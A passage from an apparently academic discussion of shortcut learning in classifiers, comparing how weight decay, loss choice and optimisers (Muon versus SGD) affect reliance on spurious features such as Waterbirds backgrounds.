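These results fit the Waterbirds experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, in which models trained with a strong weight penalty had much lower worst-group accuracy. They seem to conflict with Puli and colleagues' finding that large weight decay can help. However, Puli and colleagues also raised the learning rate and used worst-group accuracy to decide when to stop training, so their comparison does not isolate the effect of weight decay.

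### Changes of order and changes of strength

The order in which a classifier favours features depends on the loss function and any weight penalty, as well as the data. On Puli and colleagues' linear data, cross-entropy training produced a classifier that followed the shortcut, but squared-error training would find the core feature exactly, because that feature equals the label. When the core feature varies in size, cross-entropy can have the advantage. A weight penalty can also reverse the order if the shortcut is larger than the core feature.

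All of these reversals come from linear models, in which the two features need equally simple rules. Shah and colleagues tested features with a large gap in complexity, a linear feature and slabs, and none of the optimisers they tried changed which one the network used. The evidence from photographs concerns how strongly networks rely on the background. Margin losses raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 5 to 10 points, but this does not establish that any network switched from following the background to following the bird.

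Muon and SGD differ mainly in how strongly they respond to a change in the data. Brightening the pixel increased reliance on the shortcut with both optimisers, but accuracy depended far more on the pixel's brightness under SGD. A forecast based only on brightness could therefore be right about the direction of the change but wrong about its size.
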